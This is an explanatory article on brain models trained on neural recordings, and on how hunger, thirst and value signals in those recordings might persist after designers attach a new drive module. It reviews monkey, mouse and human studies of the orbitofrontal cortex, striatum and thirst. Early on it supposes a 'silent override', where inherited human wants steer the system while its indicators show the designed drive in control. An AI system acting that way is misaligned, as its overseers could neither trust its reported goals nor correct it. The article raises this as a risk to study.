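# Human motivation in brain recordings and its effect on brain models given new drives

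## What is a brain model trained on recordings, and why give it new drives?

A brain model trained on recordings is an artificial neural network that learns to predict the activity of a living brain. Researchers record the brain while the subject watches, listens or acts, and they adjust the network until its predictions match the recordings. Some writers on artificial intelligence argue that, with enough brain activity and behaviour to learn from, the network could run by itself as a rough working copy of a human mind. Such a copy would have learned from people who were hungry, bored or hopeful during the recordings. Its designers might then want to give it goals of their own choosing, which raises the question of what would happen to the goals it had learned from those people.

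Nobody has built such a hybrid, so all the evidence about it is by analogy. That evidence comes from experiments on animals and people, from the theory of reinforcement learning (the study of how systems learn from reward), and from work on other kinds of trained networks.

### From recording to rollout

Engineers would first record a person's brain activity, using implanted electrodes, a scanner or scalp sensors, while recording their behaviour with cameras and microphones. They would then train a network, called a *predictor*, to predict what comes next in both recordings from what came before and what the person saw and heard. Finally, they would stop giving it recordings and feed it its own forecast as input, so that it forecasts the next moment. Repeating this step produces a *rollout*, which grows by a little more brain activity and behaviour each time. Language models write text in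 much the same way, generating each word fragment based on the fragments already written.

Errors matter more in a rollout than in ordinary prediction, because each one becomes part of the next input. After a while the predictor may reach states that no recording contains.

Mitelut (2024), in *A theory of neural emulators*, puts the scheme into symbols. Divide the brain into parcels, which may be single neurons or whole lumps of tissue. Let *w*(*t*) stand for the activity of all the parcels at time *t*, and *s*(*t*) for the stimuli reaching the brain. Two functions, both learned from data, then do the work:

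*w*(*t*) = *R*( *w*(*t*−1), *s*(*t*−1) )

behaviour at time *t* = *E*( *w*(*t*) )

*R* carries brain activity forward by one step and *E* reads behaviour off it. Both can be black-box networks, and neither has to match any mechanism that neuroscientists know. Mitelut expects accuracy to rise with finer parcels and more data. (The theory also has a function for conscious states, and the bold claim that a good enough emulator might have them. Nothing about drives depends on that.)

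Mitelut thinks a laboratory could collect enough data. He counts each reading from each parcel as one token, the unit in which developers of language models measure text. At a thousand readings a second, one rodent recorded for 30 days at 32 sites yields on the order of 100 billion tokens. Fifteen rodents recorded for two years at 128 sites yield about 100 trillion, roughly the number Mitelut estimates was used to train GPT-4. But a thousand consecutive readings probably hold much less information than a thousand words, because brain activity often changes little from one millisecond to the next.

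### The other route, through the wiring diagram

The better-known plan for copying a brain starts from anatomy. Technicians preserve a brain after death, cut it into sections some tens of nanometres thick, photograph them under an electron microscope and trace every neuron and connection to produce a wiring diagram, or connectome. Modellers then describe each cell and synapse mathematically and run the model as a simulation. *State of Brain Emulation* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) counts several complete connectomes of the adult fruit fly. It reports that reconstruction cost roughly $100 per neuron in recent work on larval zebrafish, down from about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm connectome. But electron microscopy reveals little about which transmitters and receptors are at a synapse, and nobody can yet reliably infer what a circuit does from its structure alone.

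Recordings avoid that problem but create another. Zanichelli and colleagues call a model a simulation if it matches a system's outputs, and an emulation only if it does so by implementing the same internal causes at some chosen level of detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It may reproduce the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make one up, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain.

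Brain recordings give a model more to learn from than a diary does. Mitelut argues that a network trained to predict neural activity and behaviour together will learn the causal pathways between them, so that prediction alone can be enough to produce an emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues are less hopeful, because passive recordings often fail to determine a model's parameters uniquely. They want experiments that switch chosen neurons on and off. Byrnes (2023), in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, doubts more broadly that anyone will copy a brain without first working out what its parts are for. On present evidence, the cautious position looks better supported. A network could reproduce the outward signs of wanting something without having whatever produces wanting in a brain, and a good prediction score would not reveal the difference.

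Lifelike movement would not show that a brain model is accurate either. The company Eon Systems showed a virtual fly whose brain model came from a connectome, but it had used reinforcement learning to connect the brain model to the body. The neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga told The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, that any random network connected in that way might produce a walking fly. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering and a co-author of *State of Brain Emulation*, did not entirely disagree, and said that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) made the point with a deliberately absurd example. They took a network based on a worm's connectome and trained a second network to turn its activity into the walking of a fly. Anyone who adds a new component to a brain model faces the same problem, because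 the behavior may come from the trained connection between them rather than from the brain model.

### Brain imitation learning and "lo-fi" uploading

The idea of training a network on brain recordings developed more on forums and personal websites than in journals. Gwern (2018), in *WBE and DRL*, credits it to starspawn0, a Reddit commenter who had described it a year earlier. Gwern presents it as a middle way between whole brain emulation (WBE), which copies one brain neuron by neuron, and deep reinforcement learning (DRL), which trains a network from scratch. Engineers would use brain data to guide the network's training. For example, a network learning to drive could also learn where human drivers look, so it would not have to work out which parts of the road matter on its own. In a more ambitious version, researchers would record many people's brains as they view the same images, and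 each training step would adjust a single network to better match one person's activity. The aim is for the network to learn whatever general method all those brains share, not to upload a particular person.

Gwern calls this "brain imitation learning" and concedes that some simpler approach with much more ordinary data would usually work as well. Forum commenters who later summarized the proposal as recording, training and running got the same reply. There is an enormous amount of video and very few hours of brain recordings, so engineers who only want capable AI will use the video. Gwern's bibliography on the subject, the *‘brain imitation learning’ directory*, now has entries from 2026, but most of them cover narrower topics such as gaze, scalp recordings and vision.

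Foresight Institute's *Workshop Presentation Group 4*, from a 2023 workshop on whole brain emulation, describes a related plan for a "lo-fi" upload of a mouse. Jacob Cannell and Gwern were among the people interested in pursuing it. The group proposed to record a mouse's whole life on video and audio, infer an artificial network that would make a virtual mouse behave like the real one, and use a connectome scan to make the match closer. These recordings would not include brain activity. In *Lo-fi Approaches for Uploading*, a talk for the same institute, Mitelut by contrast proposed data sets that combine neural recordings with weeks of natural rodent behaviour.

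The argument for the lo-fi plan draws on distillation, a standard machine learning technique in which engineers train one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a large trained network, the teacher, on many inputs. The student often learns faster than it would from raw data, because the teacher's outputs contain information about how the teacher solves the problem. The argument treats a brain as a teacher that evolution and experience have already trained. Its inputs and outputs indirectly encode the computation that links them, so a student with enough of both could recover a good part of that computation without anyone understanding it.

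If the argument holds, it applies to motivation as well as skills. A person's outputs depend on both what they can do and what they want, and distillation has no step that separates the two. For example, a student model that learned to find its way through a supermarket from a thousand people would have learned from people who were there to buy food, so it might have picked up that goal along with the skill.

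### What exists in 2025 and 2026

*A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026) presents TRIBE v2, a model from Meta that predicts functional MRI scans of the human brain. These scans track blood flow as a sign of neural activity, with a delay of several seconds, and each measured point covers many thousands of neurons. TRIBE v2 takes in a film, a podcast or a text, processes it with existing AI models for video, sound and language, and predicts the response across the brain. The researchers used more than 1,000 hours of scans from 720 people, 25 of whom supplied the training data.

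The model predicts brain responses well by the standards of the field. On one data set, its predictions correlated at nearly 0.4 with the average response of people who were not in its training data, about twice the figure for the median individual in that group. When the researchers ran classic experiments on the model instead of on volunteers, it reproduced the known areas that respond to faces, places and written words. Its accuracy rose with the amount of training data and had not levelled off when all the available data had been used.

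The closest counterpart for animals is Wang and colleagues' 2025 model, which predicts how neurons in the mouse visual cortex respond to video. d'Ascoli and colleagues cite it as part of the same move towards large predictive models.

Models of this kind predict brain responses but do not pursue goals. TRIBE v2 takes only the stimulus as input, not past brain activity, so its predictions cannot be fed back in to produce a rollout. Its makers say its most basic limitation is that it treats the brain as "a passive observer of naturalistic stimuli" and leaves out the brain's role in action. Researchers do study forecasting from past brain activity, and Zanichelli and colleagues report the first standard benchmarks for it, but this is still far from a predictor that produces human behaviour for hours on end.

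The other obstacle is incomplete coverage of the brain. Electrodes can now record several thousand neurons at once, and light-based methods can record about a million in the cortex of a mouse. But according to Zanichelli and colleagues, no method has recorded the individual spikes of more than 90 per cent of a brain's neurons at the same time in any species. Coverage is even sparser for neuromodulators and neuropeptides, the chemicals that change how whole populations of neurons respond. In people, methods that record the whole brain cannot resolve single cells.

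### Why anyone would attach a drive module

A *drive module* is a component, specified by designers, that supplies the needs or rewards the whole system is meant to serve. One reason to add one is that current recordings mostly miss the hypothalamus, a small structure at the base of the brain, and the brainstem below it. Hunger, thirst, body temperature and many hormones depend on these two regions. TRIBE v2 scores two to three times lower in the regions beneath the cortex than in the cortex itself, and its inputs of sight, sound and language don't include the state of the body. Its subjects were also lying in scanners, mostly watching films or listening to stories, which is a poor way to study appetite. A model that predicts the average of many people also tends to lose the differences between them, such as how hungry each person was.

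A model trained on such recordings would represent the cortex fairly well but include little of the machinery that signals the body's needs to it. During a rollout, it would also have no stomach to produce hunger signals. Something has to replace these missing signals if the system is to act with any persistence, and an artificial hypothalamus is an obvious candidate.

Designers may also just want different goals. Gwern's version of the idea values brain data for the abilities it might transfer, such as learning a new category from a few examples. A company that used those abilities to run a warehouse would have no use for a system that also wanted lunch, or the approval of its colleagues. It would specify a drive to keep the shelves stocked and hope that the rest of the predictor served as neutral equipment. (Gwern also floats the opposite policy, in which human brain activity itself supplies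 the reward.)

### A hungry person chooses a snack

Whether the equipment is neutral depends on what the recordings contain. Suppose a woman who has missed lunch stops at a vending machine. Her hunger is a *need state*, a bodily condition that changes what is worth pursuing. She looks at a chocolate bar and a bag of nuts, and some of her neurons fire more for the one she would rather have. This is a *value signal*, activity that varies with how much an option or outcome is worth to the subject. She pays for the chocolate, and as the bar begins to move, other activity varies with how good she predicts it will taste. This is *reward expectation*, and it comes before the reward. Then the bar gets stuck. The difference between the reward she received and the reward she expected is a *reward prediction error*, here a negative one.

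Three regions recur in research on such moments. Activity in the *orbitofrontal cortex* (OFC), above the eyes, tracks what a person expects to get and how much they value it, such as the chocolate and how good it will be. Neuroscientists link the *anterior cingulate cortex* (ACC), on the inner surface of the frontal lobe, to evaluating actions, effort and changes of plan, such as whether to shake the machine or walk to the shop. The *striatum*, below the cortex, receives input from the cortex and from neurons that release dopamine. It takes part in learning and selecting actions, and so helps determine whether she presses that button again tomorrow. These roles overlap, and signals related to value appear in all three regions.

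The recording may not include the hypothalamus, where much of her hunger originates, but it does capture its effects on how strongly the OFC responds to the chocolate, how long she stands there and what she does when the bar sticks. A predictor trained on many such recordings would probably learn these effects, because they help it forecast what comes next. *Residual motivation* means the human wants, reward expectations and need states that enter a predictor in this way.

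Now the warehouse company attaches its drive module. The new drive might take over completely, because the predictor had only learned to describe human wants and was never driven by them. The new drive might instead mix with the old wants, so that the system keeps the shelves stocked but shows a slight, unexplained preference for chocolate. Or the old wants might determine what the system does whenever the two conflict, while every indicator on the drive module suggests that the module is controlling the system. The company would be least likely to notice this last case, a *silent override*.

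## What value and reward signals do the recordings contain?

The warehouse company would inherit a liking for chocolate only if that liking had left a trace in the recordings. Researchers have found such value signals in monkeys, rodents and people, most famously in the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) but also in many areas not usually considered reward areas. They disagree about whether these signals reflect value itself or something that usually accompanies it, such as how closely the subject is paying attention or which hand she is about to move. A predictor could use the signals to improve its forecasts either way, but it might be learning about attention or movement rather than value.

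### Juice, snacks and the orbitofrontal cortex

Experimenters have to infer what an option is worth to an animal from its choices. If a monkey chooses one drop of grape juice over two drops of apple juice, wavers when offered three drops of apple, and chooses the apple at four, then one drop of grape is worth about three of apple to that monkey. The experimenter can then put every offer on a single scale. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad used this method in 2006 while recording single neurons in the OFC. *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value* (Padoa-Schioppa and Cai, 2011) describes the three kinds of cell found in those recordings. *Offer value* cells fired according to the value of one particular juice. *Chosen value* cells fired according to the value of whichever juice the monkey chose. *Chosen juice* cells, which the original paper called taste cells, signalled only which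 juice the monkey chose. These variables explained the population's activity better than the many others the researchers tested, including the difference between the two values and their sum.

The cells' activity did not depend on whether the apple juice appeared on the left or the right, or on which way the monkey had to move its eyes to get it. The OFC therefore represented the monkey's preference separately from the movement that expressed it, and a predictor trained on these cells could learn the preference without learning the movement.

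The code is not fixed, however. An article from WashU Medicine, where Padoa-Schioppa works, explains that a neuron which values grape juice now may value kiwi punch later, when the choice is between kiwi and peach. The cells also adjust to the range of values on offer. According to *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions*, an offer value cell fires in a straight line with value, and the slope of the line is inversely proportional to the range:

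firing rate = baseline + (*c* / range) × value

Here *c* is a constant for the cell. If *c* is 10 spikes per second and offers run from 0 to 2, an offer worth 1 adds 5 spikes per second. If offers run from 0 to 10, an offer worth 5 adds the same amount. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai report that full adjustment seems to take at least 10 to 20 trials. A predictor could forecast such a cell's firing accurately only if it also tracked the subject's recent offers.

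Worth depends on cost as well as on taste and quantity. Setogawa, Mizuhiki and colleagues (2019), in *Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making*, trained two monkeys to choose between bars on a screen. The brightness of a bar stood for one, two or four drops of liquid, and its length for one, two or four trials of work. The team fitted the choices with exponential discounting, which in its usual form is

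*V* = *R* e^(−*kD*)

where *R* is the reward, *D* the workload and *k* the rate at which work eats into the reward. One monkey's average *k* was 0.46, which makes four drops for four trials worth about the same as one drop for one trial.

Of the 256 OFC neurons recorded, 67.6 per cent tracked the value of the first bar shown. Firing varied with both reward and workload in 42.2 per cent of neurons, with reward alone in 20.3 per cent, and with workload alone in 16.8 per cent. In one example neuron, the value of the bar on the screen explained 30 per cent of the variation in firing when the first bar appeared and 48 per cent when the second did. Even in this well-tuned neuron, more than half of the variation was therefore left to other variables.

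The signals also changed as the monkey decided. While the second bar was visible, 21.9 per cent of the neurons best matched the difference in value between the two bars. By the time of the choice, that share had dropped to 4.7 per cent, and the share matching the value of the chosen bar had risen from 6.6 to 20.7 per cent. Recordings of this sequence would give a predictor training data on both the comparison and its result.

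Neurons encode value differently in other tasks. *Neuronal evidence for good-based economic decisions under variable action costs* reports on 786 OFC neurons from two monkeys. Some tied value to a type of juice, while others tied it to whichever option had the higher, or lower, action cost. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai point out that in rodents, separate groups of OFC cells encode the amount of food and the delay before it arrives, and many are sensitive to location. Researchers who build a predictor from mice can record far more of the brain than they could in monkeys, but they may find a less unified value signal.

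The closest human counterpart is *Electrophysiological population dynamics reveal context dependencies during decision making* (Shih, Yu and colleagues, 2023). Its participants were 20 epilepsy patients whose doctors had placed thin electrodes, each with several recording contacts, deep in their brains. The patients looked at pictures of snacks and stated the most they would pay for each, from 0 to 200 New Taiwan dollars, under auction rules that made honest bids the best strategy. The team measured high-gamma activity, voltage fluctuations at 80 to 150 cycles per second, which researchers treat as a rough sum of the activity of neurons near a contact.

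Averaged over 166 contacts in the OFC, high-gamma activity rose with the bid for the snack on the screen. It also fell with the bid for the previous snack, although the order of snacks was random. Both effects appeared within 0.4 seconds of the picture. Individually, 29 per cent of the contacts carried a significant signal. Of these, 52 per cent reflected only the current snack, 31 per cent only the previous one and 17 per cent both. The largest single pattern of variation across all the contacts reflected the previous snack, and the second largest reflected the current one. The effect of the previous snack remained after the team controlled for response times, bids of zero and the carry-over of brain activity from one trial to the next.

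After a high bid, patients tended to bid high again. This effect was significant in 10 of the 20 patients and also appeared in 25 of 35 healthy volunteers. So an expensive snack lowered the OFC signal for the next snack but raised the bid for it. A predictor trained on both the OFC signal and the bids would have to learn these opposite effects, and would be wrong if it treated the size of the OFC signal as a measure of how much a person wanted the snack.

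The same patients had contacts elsewhere in the brain, which allows a rough comparison between regions on one task.

| Region | Contacts with a significant value signal | Group average reflected |
|---|---|---|
| OFC | 29% | current and previous snack |
| Hippocampus | 28% | current and previous snack |
| Insula | 27% | current and previous snack |
| Amygdala | 10% | current snack |
| Anterior and middle cingulate | about 15% | previous snack |
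| Posterior cingulate | about 15% | previous snack |
| Intraparietal sulcus | about 15% | neither |

### The anterior cingulate cortex and the striatum

The low figure for the cingulate cortex may be due more to the auction than to the region, since naming a price takes little effort and no change of plan. The evidence is stronger in monkeys. Shidara and Richmond, two members of Setogawa's team, reported in 2002 that the firing of single ACC neurons varies with how strongly a monkey expects a reward. Hayden and Platt found in 2010 that single ACC neurons carry information about both reward and action. Wallis and colleagues found neurons in several frontal areas, including the OFC, whose firing depended on the amount of juice, its probability and the physical effort needed to get it.

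Other experimenters showed monkeys two options one after the other to separate valuing from comparing. *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (Hayden and Niv, 2021) reviews the results. Activity in the ACC varied with the value of the first option, then with the difference in value between the two once the second appeared. Even the response to the first option contained information about how likely the monkey was to choose it. These neurons seem to track a developing decision more than the value of an option. Changing plans depends on noticing that the situation has changed, and *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* (Barack, 2025) lists the ACC among the areas that may represent which stage or rule of a task is in force.

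Researchers look in the striatum for *action values*, meaning the value of doing a particular thing, such as pressing the left-hand button, rather than the value of a particular good. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* lists the dorsomedial striatum among the regions where others have found signals of subjective value. But a neuron that fires more before a good action may only reflect a tendency to choose that action. Hayden and Niv describe a 2011 experiment by Li and Daw in which people chose between two options and then saw what both would have paid. Someone who kept a separate value for each option would adjust each according to its own result. The participants' choices, and the prediction-error signals in scans of their striatum, better fitted a learner that lowered one option whenever it raised the other. This pattern fits learned tendencies better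 than learned values.

Recordings from inside the human striatum are rare. In Shih's patients, the group average for the striatum showed no significant value signal, but the team still reported some evidence of one there. Since value signals are patchy even in the OFC, an average could easily miss them.

Most of the dopamine in the striatum comes from cells whose bodies are in the midbrain. These cells are the best-known source of reward prediction errors. An ordinary electrode in the striatum records the voltage of the striatum's own cells, so researchers need a chemical or fluorescent sensor to measure dopamine there. A predictor trained on the striatal cells' spikes would have to infer the dopamine signal from its effects on those cells, which also respond to input from the cortex. It might do this well for familiar rewards and badly for a surprise unlike any in its training data.

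### What each recording method passes on

Recordings of single neurons give a predictor the most detail. They separate cells that fire more for a better option from cells that fire less, both of which are found in the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC). However, the monkey recordings typically cover a few hundred cells in animals that have practised one task for a long time, so the motivation they capture is mostly for juice.

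A contact in a patient's brain pools the signals of all the neurons around it. If equal numbers of neurons raise and lower their firing as value increases, their signals could cancel, and the recording would look flat even though the neurons carry information about value. The method has the advantage of recording people who want ordinary things, and it also picks up slower rhythms. In Shih's patients, rhythms below 30 cycles per second carried the value signals with their signs reversed, falling with the current snack's value and rising with the previous one's. Some of this slow activity was related to the coming bid before the picture appeared, partly because some patients bid much the same every time or based their bids heavily on the previous one. A predictor could learn these bidding habits without learning what the person likes.

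Functional MRI records the whole brain and has been used to study a wide range of pleasures. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* cites scans in which the striatum and the lower middle part of the frontal lobe respond to the subjective value of money, smells, tastes, attractive faces and beautiful scenery. But the signal is weak. In *Outcome contingency selectively affects the neural coding of outcomes*, researchers used activity in the striatum and large parts of the prefrontal and parietal cortex to distinguish high rewards from low ones, with an average accuracy of 60.5 per cent, where guessing would give 50. They caution that differences in attention or preparation for movement might contribute to this result.

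Value signals also tend to appear nearer the midline in scans than in recordings of single neurons. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai suggest several reasons, including that the MRI signal often fades or distorts in the central OFC, where the juice neurons are. A model trained only on functional MRI, such as TRIBE v2, would therefore have poor data on the cells that show the clearest value signals in monkeys.

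### How far reward signals spread

The largest survey of a mammal's brain at work suggests that leaving the OFC and the striatum out of a predictor's training data would not keep human wants out of the predictor. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues for the International Brain Laboratory, 2025) reports recordings made by 12 laboratories in 139 mice. The laboratories used 699 probes to record 621,733 units, some of them clusters of several neurons, in 279 brain areas. After strict tests, they could confidently treat 75,708 of the units as single neurons.

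Each mouse saw a striped patch on one side of a screen and turned a wheel to bring it to the centre. The mouse got water for a correct turn, and a burst of noise and a two-second wait for an incorrect one. Over long runs of trials, the patch was four times as likely to appear on one side as on the other. The mice used this bias to get water on 58.7 per cent of trials even when the patch was invisible, so the data contain the effects of expectation as well as of sight. Signals related to the patch were confined to a fairly narrow set of regions, but many neurons across essentially the whole brain responded to the delivery and drinking of the reward.

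Some of this spread must come from something other than reward, because mice lick when they get water and hear a noise when they fail. Meshulam and colleagues also found signals of upcoming movement almost everywhere. Wang, Kurgyis and colleagues (2025) used video of mice to predict the activity of more than 50,000 neurons from the animals' movements. *Brain-wide analysis reveals movement encoding structured across and within brain areas* reports movement signals in sensory as well as motor regions, strongest in areas close to the circuits that control the muscles. A neuron that responds when water arrives may therefore be tracking the tongue's movement rather than the reward.

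Motor cortex activity also reflects whether a reward has just been received. *A Brain to Spine Interface for Transferring Artificial Sensory Information* describes pairs of rats in which signals from one animal's brain stimulated the other's spinal cord. When the second rat responded correctly, the first got an extra reward. In the three seconds before the next trial, slow rhythms of 5 to 9.5 cycles per second were stronger in the first rat's motor cortex, sensory cortex and striatum if it had missed the extra reward than if it had received it. The difference held in two experiments, of 13 and 16 sessions. A rat that misses a reward may well fidget, so movement could explain part of this difference too. Either way, a predictor trained only on motor cortex would receive information about whether the last attempt had brought the extra reward.

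### What the signals stand for

Padoa-Schioppa and Cai hold that the main function of the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) is to compute subjective value. In one experiment they cite, male monkeys gave up juice for the chance to look at pictures of females, and OFC neurons tracked the combined value of the juice and the picture. They also point to *menu invariance*, the finding that a neuron's response to apple juice does not depend on whether the alternative is grape juice or water. If values do not change with the alternatives, an animal that prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C, and animals usually do. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* adds causal support by reporting that weak electrical currents in the OFC disrupt the comparison of values.

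On this theory, a predictor's training data would contain one number for each option, already combining its taste, size, cost and appeal to a hungry person. Learning that number would be an efficient way to predict both brain activity and behaviour, so a good predictor would probably learn it, and with it much of how the person values things.

Hayden and Niv doubt that the brain normally computes such a number. They accept that neural activity correlates with value, but note that experimenters infer value from choices, so anything that influences choice will also correlate with value, including attention, surprise and the vigour of a movement. They also argue that a code for an option's identity can be mistaken for a code for its value. With only three or four options in an experiment, some neurons will by chance respond most to the best option and least to the worst, others will do the reverse,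 and most will show no clear order. Recordings from the OFC look roughly like this.

Hayden and Niv also cite an early study in which neurons responded weakly to an option when it was paired with a better one and strongly when it was paired with a worse one, as though they signalled relative preference. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai had already offered another explanation, that the neurons had adapted to the range of values, which differed between pairs. Hayden and Niv acknowledge this explanation but consider preference the simpler one, and they say that in most studies the response to an option depends to some extent on the alternatives.

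A decisive test of whether neurons encode value on a common scale would be to show two offers of 0.1 ml of juice together for the first time. If the neurons do use such a scale, they should respond as they do to one familiar offer of 0.2 ml. Their response should also stay the same when an experimenter makes a monkey like an option more by showing it more often. Hayden and Niv knew of nobody who had run the first test, but they report that activity in the orbitofrontal cortex does change when an option is shown more often.

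Some data come close to the first test. In experiments described on Wolfram Schultz's *Orbitofrontal cortex neurons* page, monkeys chose between bundles of two rewards, and a single OFC neuron responded similarly to bundles with different contents that the monkey liked equally. In 57.8 per cent of Setogawa's 173 value-related neurons, activity fitted the combined value of reward and workload better than either alone. Both results count against a pure identity code. But they don't separate worth from preference, because the experimenters derived worth from the monkeys' preferences in both cases.

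Hayden and Niv's alternative comes from reinforcement-learning theory, where some algorithms learn what to do without storing what each action is worth. In an *actor-critic* system, a critic estimates how well things are going overall, and an actor adjusts its tendency to take each action. If four actions yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice, the actor may end up with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It then always picks the third action, which is tied for best, but its weights don't show that the fourth is just as good or that the second is better than the first.

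People sometimes make choices that don't follow a single scale of value. In an experiment by Palminteri and colleagues, participants learned which of two options won more often, and which of two others lost less often. When offered the option that won less often against the one that lost less often, they tended to choose the second, which had been the better choice in its own pair, even though the first had better results on average. A predictor trained on data from such people would learn their preferences without learning a scale of value. A researcher might find no value for chocolate in the predictor, even though it would still choose chocolate.

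A third view is that the OFC holds a *cognitive map*, a representation of the states a task can produce and how one leads to another. In Barack's example, a pedestrian who waits at a crossing stays on the south pavement, while one who walks ends up on the north pavement or in hospital, each with some probability. Many states are hidden, because nothing in view identifies them. In a study by Schuck and colleagues, people judged the age of either the face or the house in a blended picture, and had to remember which one they were judging. Scans of the medial OFC revealed this and other unseen facts about the task. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, add that animals do not need the OFC for simple choices between options whose value they have experienced directly, which is hard to explain if the region's main function is to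 supply values.

Defenders of value theory reply that the values an animal learns from rewards need not be the values it uses to choose. But Miller and colleagues reported in *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice* that silencing the OFC in rats impaired learning but not choice. The map theory also has problems. Barack notes that the hippocampus and the ACC also seem to represent task states, and that monkeys with extensive OFC damage did as well as healthy ones on a task that required them to keep track of an unseen strategy.

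Knudsen and Wallis propose a compromise, in which the central OFC sets or updates the values of states that other regions also represent. This fits the mixed findings better than either theory alone, though it has not yet been tested by addition. If it is right, recordings from the woman at the vending machine would represent the stuck chocolate bar, the shop round the corner, and how good each prospect looked to her at that moment. A predictor could learn the layout of her situation and the value of each prospect together, because every recording it was trained on contained both.

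## How do hunger and thirst appear in the recordings, and can an artificial drive signal replace them?

Hunger makes people want food more. Neuroscientists can look for that effect in animals by recording a neuron's response to a food, feeding the animal until it refuses more, and presenting the same food again. They can also switch on the neurons that signal hunger or thirst in an animal that has just eaten or drunk its fill. Such stimulation experiments come closest to attaching a drive module to a brain, although the brain already had those drives.

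### Feeding an animal until it refuses

For *Hunger and Satiety Modify the Responses of Olfactory and Visual Neurons*, Critchley and Rolls (1996) recorded from the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) of three macaques. In most of the smell experiments, they fed the monkey blackcurrant juice in portions of 20 to 50 ml. They scored its behaviour from +2, when it reached for the juice with its hands and mouth, to −2, when it clenched its teeth and pushed the juice away. Before the meal, one neuron fired at 26.7 spikes per second to the smell of blackcurrant. Afterwards it fired at 17, no faster than when there was nothing to smell. Its response to banana, which the monkey had not been eating, rose from 29 to 36.

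Seven of the nine neurons that responded to food smells, and eight of the nine that responded to the sight of food, selectively lost some or all of their response to the eaten food. Averaged over eight of the smell neurons, excluding one that barely changed, the response to the eaten food fell to 30 per cent of its original value, while responses to other smells held steady. Eighteen neurons is a small sample, but *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity* (Rolls, 2021) reports the same pattern for taste, with most food-related neurons in the region no longer responding to a food once the monkey is full of it.

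Rolls found this effect, *sensory-specific satiety*, partly by luck. He was recording from a neuron in the hypothalamus of a monkey that had eaten its fill of something sweet, and the neuron had stopped responding to that food. When he pulled a peanut out of his pocket, the neuron fired strongly, and the monkey ate the peanut.

Hunger has both food-specific and general effects on the OFC. Rolls attributes the food-specific part at least partly to connections onto OFC neurons that adapt over roughly the length of one course of a meal. Signals from the gut and elsewhere in the body add the more general effect. A designer who replaced hunger with one number would capture only the general effect. The resulting system might want chocolate just as much after eating a lot of it, or lose interest in all foods at once.

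People show the same selectivity. Critchley and Rolls describe a 1973 experiment in which volunteers rated smells before and after a meal. Meat, cheese, fish and honey smelled less pleasant afterwards, but lavender and ink did not. In brain scans reviewed in *Recent Advances in Neural Circuits for Taste Perception in Hunger*, the drop in a taste's pleasantness closely tracked a drop in OFC activity. Such scans would contain different responses to the same food, so a predictor trained on them would be more accurate if it could infer what the person had recently eaten.

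### Thirst across the mouse brain

Neurons that respond less to food after a meal indicate hunger only when food is present. *Thirst regulates motivated behavior through modulation of brainwide neural population dynamics*, by Allen, Chen and colleagues, found that thirst affects brain activity even before a mouse smells a cue for water. The team recorded 23,881 neurons in 34 regions of the mouse brain, over 87 sessions with 21 mice. Each mouse was thirsty at the start of a session, and its head was held still. On two-thirds of trials it smelled an odour that meant it could lick a spout for water, and on the rest an odour that meant nothing. The mice responded to the water odour almost every time until they had drunk enough, which took an average of 226 trials. The team then kept presenting the odours for dozens more trials.

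In a thirsty mouse, the water odour set off a wave of activity that began in smell regions within about 150 milliseconds and reached every recorded region within about 300, before the first lick at 860 milliseconds. In a sated mouse, the same odour produced a weaker, brief response. Across the brain, 54 per cent of neurons changed their firing during the task.

More surprisingly, in the quiet second before the odour, the firing of 8,395 neurons (35 per cent of the total) varied with whether the mouse was thirsty or sated. They made up a large share of the neurons in every region. As the mouse became sated, some fired more and a slightly larger number fired less.

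To measure the pattern as a whole, Allen and colleagues gave each neuron a weight and added up the weighted firing rates:

state score = *a*₁*r*₁ + *a*₂*r*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*r*ₙ

Here *r*₁ is the firing rate of the first neuron and *a*₁ is its weight. The researchers chose the weights to separate thirsty from sated trials as widely as possible before the odour arrived. They made similar scores for the odour and for the behaviour that followed. The three scores captured about half of the task-related variation in average activity, with 19.6 per cent for state, 9.2 per cent for odour and 20.1 per cent for behaviour.

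The state score stayed high throughout a thirsty trial, whichever odour the mouse smelled. Over a session, it started high, dipped a little in the middle, fell about halfway as the mouse slowed down, and dropped further when the mouse stopped. The odour and behaviour scores hardly changed until the mouse stopped licking. The recorded thirst signal was therefore fading while the mouse was still responding much as before.

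Allen and colleagues describe thirst as setting the initial conditions for the brain's response. In the terms of Mitelut's neural emulator, the odour is the stimulus, and thirst is already part of the brain activity when the odour arrives. The brain responds differently to the same stimulus when its starting activity is different.

A predictor trained without recordings from the hypothalamus would still have thirst in its training data, because the activity pattern associated with thirst extends through the cortex and striatum. In many regions, a simple decoder (a statistical rule that classifies brain activity) could distinguish a thirsty mouse from a sated one using only activity from the moments before the odour.

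The mice were always thirsty first and sated later, so a slow change in the electrodes or in the animals' alertness could be mistaken for satiety. The team used software to correct for electrode drift and, as a stronger check, made sated mice thirsty again without depriving them of water.

### Switching thirst back on

The check used *optogenetics*, in which researchers give chosen neurons a light-sensitive protein and then make them fire by shining light into the brain. In seven mice, Allen and colleagues targeted neurons in the subfornical organ, a small brain structure that responds to the saltiness of the blood and to a hormone involved in fluid balance. They turned on the light after each mouse had drunk its fill.

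Under stimulation, the mice started licking again. They licked on 94 per cent of water trials, compared with 97 per cent when naturally thirsty, a difference well within chance. They stopped when the stimulating light went off. The wave of activity that followed the odour returned and disappeared along with the licking.

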